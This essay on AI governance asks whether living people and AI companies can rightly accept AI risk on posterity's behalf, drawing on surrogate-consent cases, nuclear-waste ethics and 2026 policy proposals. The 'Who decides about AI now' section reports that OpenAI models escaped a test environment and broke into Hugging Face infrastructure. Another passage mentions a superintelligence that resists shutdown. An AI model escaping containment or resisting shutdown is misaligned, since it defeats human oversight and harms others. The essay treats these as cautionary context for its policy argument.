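A strict rule against surrogates with conflicts of interest would stop every living person from deciding about AI on posterity's behalf, since everyone alive has something to gain or lose. The rule can't be that strict, because somebody has to decide, even if only to refuse the risk. American judges faced a similar problem in *United States v. Will* (1980), which concerned the pay of federal judges. Every judge who could hear the case had a financial interest in it, so the Supreme Court relied on an old rule of necessity and heard it anyway. Living people can likewise decide about AI because nobody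 else exists to do it. But the rule of necessity would not have let the judge with the most money at stake decide alone while colleagues with less at stake were available.

Medicine tolerates some conflicts of interest among relatives. A daughter who decides whether to stop her father's ventilator may also inherit his house, and doctors usually accept her decision unless they have reason to suspect her. The rules are stricter for people who provide the treatment. Many American states bar a patient's doctor from serving as surrogate unless the two are related. Members of American research review boards may not help review a study in which they have a conflicting interest, though they may answer the board's questions. An AI company that decides on posterity's behalf is more like a drug company consenting to the use of its own drug on a patient than like the daughter.

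### One person's risk for another's good

On a December evening in 1941, Sarah Prince took her nine-year-old niece and ward, Betty Simmons, to offer Jehovah's Witness magazines on a street in Brockton, Massachusetts. State law prohibited girls of Betty's age from selling magazines in the street, and in *Prince v Massachusetts* (1944) the US Supreme Court upheld Prince's conviction. Justice Rutledge wrote that parents may be "free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children, who are too young to choose for themselves. Prince had stood about twenty feet from Betty, in the same street and weather. A guardian's willingness to share a risk therefore does not give her the right to impose it on a child.

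The Kentucky case *Strunk v Strunk* (1969) shows when a surrogate may put one person at risk for another's sake. Jerry Strunk was 27, had a mental age of about six and lived in a state institution. His brother Tommy, 28, was dying of kidney disease, and no other relative was a suitable donor. Their mother asked the courts to let surgeons take one of Jerry's kidneys. A psychiatrist testified that Jerry depended on Tommy so much that losing his brother would hurt him more than losing a kidney. The judges allowed the operation by four votes to three. The dissenters thought the benefit to Jerry was speculative. Tommy's need alone would not have justified the operation, because the person who bears the risk has to gain from it too.

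That gain also has to be real. In *Curran v Bosze* (1990), a father in Illinois wanted blood tests to see whether his three-year-old twins could donate bone marrow to their 12-year-old half-brother, Jean Pierre, who had leukaemia. The twins lived with their mother, who refused. They had met Jean Pierre twice. The state's Supreme Court thought it could not work out what three-year-olds would choose if they were competent, so it asked what was best for them. It held that a parent may consent to such a donation only if the parent understands the risks and benefits, the child will have emotional support from a caretaker, and the child already has a close relationship with the patient. The court refused the father's request because the twins had no such relationship with Jean Pierre, who died before it published its full opinion.

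*Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001) concerned research in Baltimore, where many old houses contained lead paint, which can damage children's brains. Researchers wanted to know whether cheap, partial repairs would protect children nearly as well as removing all the paint. They arranged for families with small children to live in partly repaired houses and regularly measured the lead in the dust and in the children's blood. Two mothers sued, and one said the researchers had waited months to tell her about dangerous dust in her home. Maryland's highest court held that a parent cannot consent to a child's participation in research that offers the child no treatment and carries any risk to the child's health. The court later explained that "any risk" meant any risk above the small ones of everyday life.

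The institute reasonably replied that its houses were probably safer than most others these families could afford. Supporters of AI similarly argue that posterity is in danger anyway. But the researchers could have warned the families sooner, and they were using the children to measure how well the repairs worked. Even when the alternative is bad, a surrogate is still obliged to reduce a danger that is easy to reduce.

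None of these cases was about people who do not exist yet, and they apply to only part of the risk from AI. A patient whose surgeon removes a diseased kidney has not made a donation, and neither has posterity when accepting AI risk is the best way to protect it. Only the risk we add for our own sake is a donation. In the earlier example, launching AI immediately carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, while waiting 16 years reduced the total to about 5%. If we launched immediately to get the cures sooner, posterity would be giving us about five percentage points of its chance of existing.

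Some people born soon could get something back through their relationship with us, as Jerry did. For example, a girl born in 2035 might love a grandmother whom AI medicine had kept alive. But people born in 2300 will have even less of a relationship with us than the twins had with Jean Pierre.

### Does sharing the danger help?

People alive today could gain health, wealth and much longer lives from AI, and some of their reasons for wanting it are sympathetic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, that he himself survived a cancer doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His urgency is understandable, but people born in 2300 have no reason to share it.

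Developers also stand to gain profit and power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told investors its potential market is worth $30 trillion. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern about safety is genuine. Similarly, the no-conflict rule disqualified the trustee of Romford Market without any finding about his character.

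Developers and their families would die in a catastrophe too, which provides some protection. Passengers are right to feel safer because the pilot is on the plane. But they would feel less safe if they learned that he was flying through a storm to reach his dying father and would receive a large bonus for landing first. The shared danger only keeps him from risks that are bad for him, and his situation may differ from theirs.

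Bostrom's simple calculation shows how much the acceptable level of AI risk can differ. Suppose a 70-year-old has 15 years left and would have 60 if AI went well. She gains life expectancy at any AI risk below 75%. A ten-year-old who has 70 years left and would have 100 if AI went well gains only if the risk is below 30%. In the earlier example, posterity's surrogate, who leaves out these gains, would have waited until the risk was about 2%. The 70-year-old could sincerely say that she would never ask posterity to take a risk she would not take herself.

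Another reply is that parents also share in the effects of their choices, and we still let them choose. A mother who moves her children to another city for her career benefits from the move, and no judge needs to approve it. But she will live with her children afterwards, see whether they are unhappy, and perhaps move back. The law is also much stricter when the danger is serious and somebody else benefits. Jerry and Tommy's mother presumably loved them both, and she still had to go to court. In Britain today, before a young child gives bone marrow to a brother or sister, an independent assessor interviews the family and a public body, the Human Tissue Authority, has to approve the donation.

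Opponents of AI can have conflicts of interest too. A worker may fear for his job, and an organisation that campaigns against AI may depend on donors who are afraid of it. These interests are usually smaller than those of a company that could make trillions of dollars, but a surrogate should ask about them.

### Consent and nuclear waste

The closest earlier debate was about nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management* (1983) calls waste disposal a paradigm of a moral problem between generations. Under the proposed neutrality criterion, the waste should leave later people in no more danger than the unmined uranium would have. A similar rule for AI would allow development as long as the total risk to posterity did not rise.

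In a 1993 article, the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette treated nuclear waste disposal as a question of consent as well as risk, much as a medical ethicist would. Nobody can ask the people who will live near a waste store in 10,000 years, so someone would have to consent as their proxy. Present people make poor proxies because they use the electricity and leave the waste to later people.

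The American government planned to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste permanently under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. *Environmental Risk and the Iron Triangle* (Shrader-Frechette, 2015) describes an alliance of industry, government and paid consultants that promoted the plan despite scientific uncertainty and strong public opposition. Consultants who hope for another contract have a reason to find the site suitable. People who test AI systems for the companies that build them may likewise have a reason to find the systems safe.

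In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting radiation doses from the site to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 350 millirem a year after that, up to a million years. The agency would compare the mean of the predicted doses with the earlier limit, but the median with the later one. In *Mortgaging the future*, Shrader-Frechette (2005) objected that the higher limit and the switch to the median both weakened the protection of later generations. Using the median can hide the worst outcomes. If four predictions give a dose of 10 and a fifth gives 1,000, the median is 10 and the mean is 208.

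The same thing can happen with expert opinion about AI. Suppose five experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50%. A surrogate who trusted all five equally should use the mean, which is nearly 12%. But a developer acting as surrogate, with an interest in going ahead, could mislead people by truthfully reporting that the median expert said 2%.

The agency had justified its later limit partly by comparing it with natural radiation. Shrader-Frechette replied that any polluter could use this argument to save money, and that it ignored fairness, compensation and consent. Her reply works better against nuclear waste than against AI. A leaking store adds to the natural radiation that people nearby already face, and the waste gives people in 10,000 years almost nothing in return, whereas safe AI might remove some of the dangers that posterity would otherwise face.

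International agencies claim that their standards for nuclear waste protect all generations fairly. In *Ethical Theory Versus Unethical Practice*, Shrader-Frechette argues that permanent disposal fails this test and that society should look for another strategy. Her 1993 book *Burying Uncertainty* had already recommended storing the waste for about a century where people could monitor and retrieve it, which would let the next few generations correct a mistake. Correcting a mistake would be much harder with advanced AI. People can withdraw a system while they still control it and do not yet depend on it, but they cannot count on retrieving a superintelligence that resists being switched off.

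### Speaking for people who do not exist

If present people are poor surrogates, they could appoint someone with fewer conflicts of interest. Wales has come closest to doing this. Under its Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, a commissioner advises public bodies and reviews whether they are taking enough account of the long term. Those bodies should normally follow the commissioner's recommendations, but may refuse with good reason. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental impact. It is hard to know how much difference she made. Her office had no veto and no power over private companies.

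The member states of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. They defined future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, and promised to take their interests into account. But the declaration is not legally binding. Governments only took note of a proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations, so posterity did not get even a nominal representative.

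One objection to any such representative is that posterity did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams think that someone who claims to represent a group normally needs the group's acceptance, which people who do not yet exist cannot give. They therefore propose a weaker test, which they compare with consent by a medical proxy. Under this test, a representative is legitimate if we can reasonably expect that future generations would approve of the representation if they could.

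Almost anyone could claim to pass that test, so Byskov and Hyams also require that representatives have lived through something like what future people will face and be motivated to act for them. Since people can fake motivation to gain status or power, Byskov and Hyams rely on psychological evidence that shared experience tends to produce empathy, which makes people more willing to help. For climate policy, they conclude that communities already suffering from climate change would be the best representatives.

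This is harder to apply to AI. Survivors of wars and epidemics know something about the background dangers, but nobody has lived in a world with superintelligence, let alone one that has gone wrong. A panel chosen for its experience would therefore know one side of the choice much better than the other. Children might be better candidates because they will live with the results longest, but they would be speaking for themselves as well as for posterity, and a ten-year-old cannot evaluate a safety test.

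The objection that posterity has not authorised its representative is weaker than it seems, because a baby does not choose its court-appointed representative either. Nor did Joseph Saikewicz choose the guardian who recommended against his chemotherapy. This arrangement is tolerable because a judge reads the guardian's report, can question it and can appoint somebody else. A child may also be able to complain about a bad guardian later. Someone could supervise posterity's representative now, but complaints from posterity would come too late.

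The supervisor would also be a living person with interests of his own. Byskov and Hyams mention that Israel has abandoned its Commission for Future Generations. The politicians who create such an office can abolish it, so its holder has a reason not to annoy them. A fixed term, a protected budget and a duty to publish reasons would help, though none would stop a parliament determined to close the office.

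Byskov and Hyams argue that a representative of future generations does not have to balance their interests against ours, just as a defence lawyer does not have to be fair to the prosecution. The institution does the balancing by deciding how much power each side has. So posterity could have an advocate who speaks only for it, while someone else makes the decision.

### Who decides about AI now

In late 2026 AI companies largely decide for themselves what to build, though the American government sometimes intervenes. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. In Europe, companies have to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI's models escaped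 a test environment in July and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. Such reports help prevent further accidents, but a regulator who receives one has not agreed to the accident it describes.

That month, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Amodei and other senior figures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their explanation that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that people may need to buy time. The letter is valuable evidence from people with an interest in going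 faster, but the signatories did not propose a reviewer or say who should decide when to slow down.

In September, the politicians behind three state AI safety laws went further. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a pace until safety work had overtaken the race to build more capable systems. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the agreement.

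At the end of that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The no-conflict rule is meant to prevent surrogates from supervising themselves.

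### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Amodei agrees that this is not enough. In his second essay, published in November, he argues that the risks of AI are not like a roll of the dice, because they depend on how people build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He proposes a law based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

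1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. The government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with roughly the access that employees have.
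4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before it could help to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. At a background risk of 0.2% a year, a 90-day delay adds less than 0.05 percentage points of danger for posterity, so it would be worthwhile if it cut AI risk from 10% to 9.9%. It is harder to say whether 90 days is long enough to find a serious fault. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January.

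David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while small ones with many specialised models cannot. His warning about a conflict of interest is fair, but a rule can be good even if the person who proposes it stands to gain. If a surgeon says patients should get a second opinion, they should still get one, though perhaps from someone with no financial ties to the surgeon. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

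Sacks would rather rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The threat of lawsuits can make companies careful about ordinary accidents, because the victims survive to sue and the company survives to pay. The threat is much weaker when an accident could kill everyone who would bring the case, judge it or pay the damages.

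### What independent review would take

In medicine, a review board or a judge has no stake in the treatment, sees the evidence beforehand, and can say no. A worried surrogate cannot provide this independent check himself. The proposals differ in how much of it they include.

| Proposal | Who would check | When | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
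| White House accord | Auditors and company boards | Up to the companies | Only if the company accepts it |
| Embedded evaluators alone | Outsiders working inside the companies | During development | No |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Government or licensed testers | Before training, internal use or release | Yes |
| Product liability | Courts | After the harm | No |

Amodei's second principle comes closest, especially if combined with embedded evaluators who could tell the agency what they saw. The principle covers internal use as well as release, which matters because a dangerous system might cause a catastrophe before any customer tried it. He also wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

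The details could still make the review useless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an earlier federal proposal under which a government centre would test models before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Under a similar rule, a hospital could operate on a patient without approval if its ethics committee missed a deadline. Licensed testers would also need to be independent of the companies whose models they test, so it would be better for the agency to choose and pay them.

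None of this is law yet. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced in July, on risk oversight and independent evaluation. Democrats will control Congress from January, but one of the professors Stanton interviewed expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Even a strong American law would not bind developers elsewhere, which is why the employees asked for an international effort.

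Better enforcement would not make governments neutral between the living and the unborn. Amodei's test is whether a model presents an unacceptable risk "to the public", and the public that elects governments is alive today. An agency could apply the test honestly, allow a risk that most voters would take for the sake of longer lives, and still leave posterity worse off. Officials may also want economic growth and a military advantage over other countries, although they are less conflicted than the developers.

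Medicine and trust law deal with this by appointing a separate representative for the person who cannot speak. None of the proposals in the table does that. A law could require the agency to hear an advocate for posterity before it allowed a dangerous system, and to answer the advocate's objections in writing. The advocate should own no shares in AI companies and should not count benefits to people now alive. This would be a small addition to Amodei's plan, and much easier than finding someone posterity would have elected.

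Posterity's advocate would sometimes have to argue for going ahead, because officials have a personal reason to refuse too often. Voters would blame an official who approved an AI that caused a disaster, but they would probably never find out that an AI he blocked could have prevented a pandemic.
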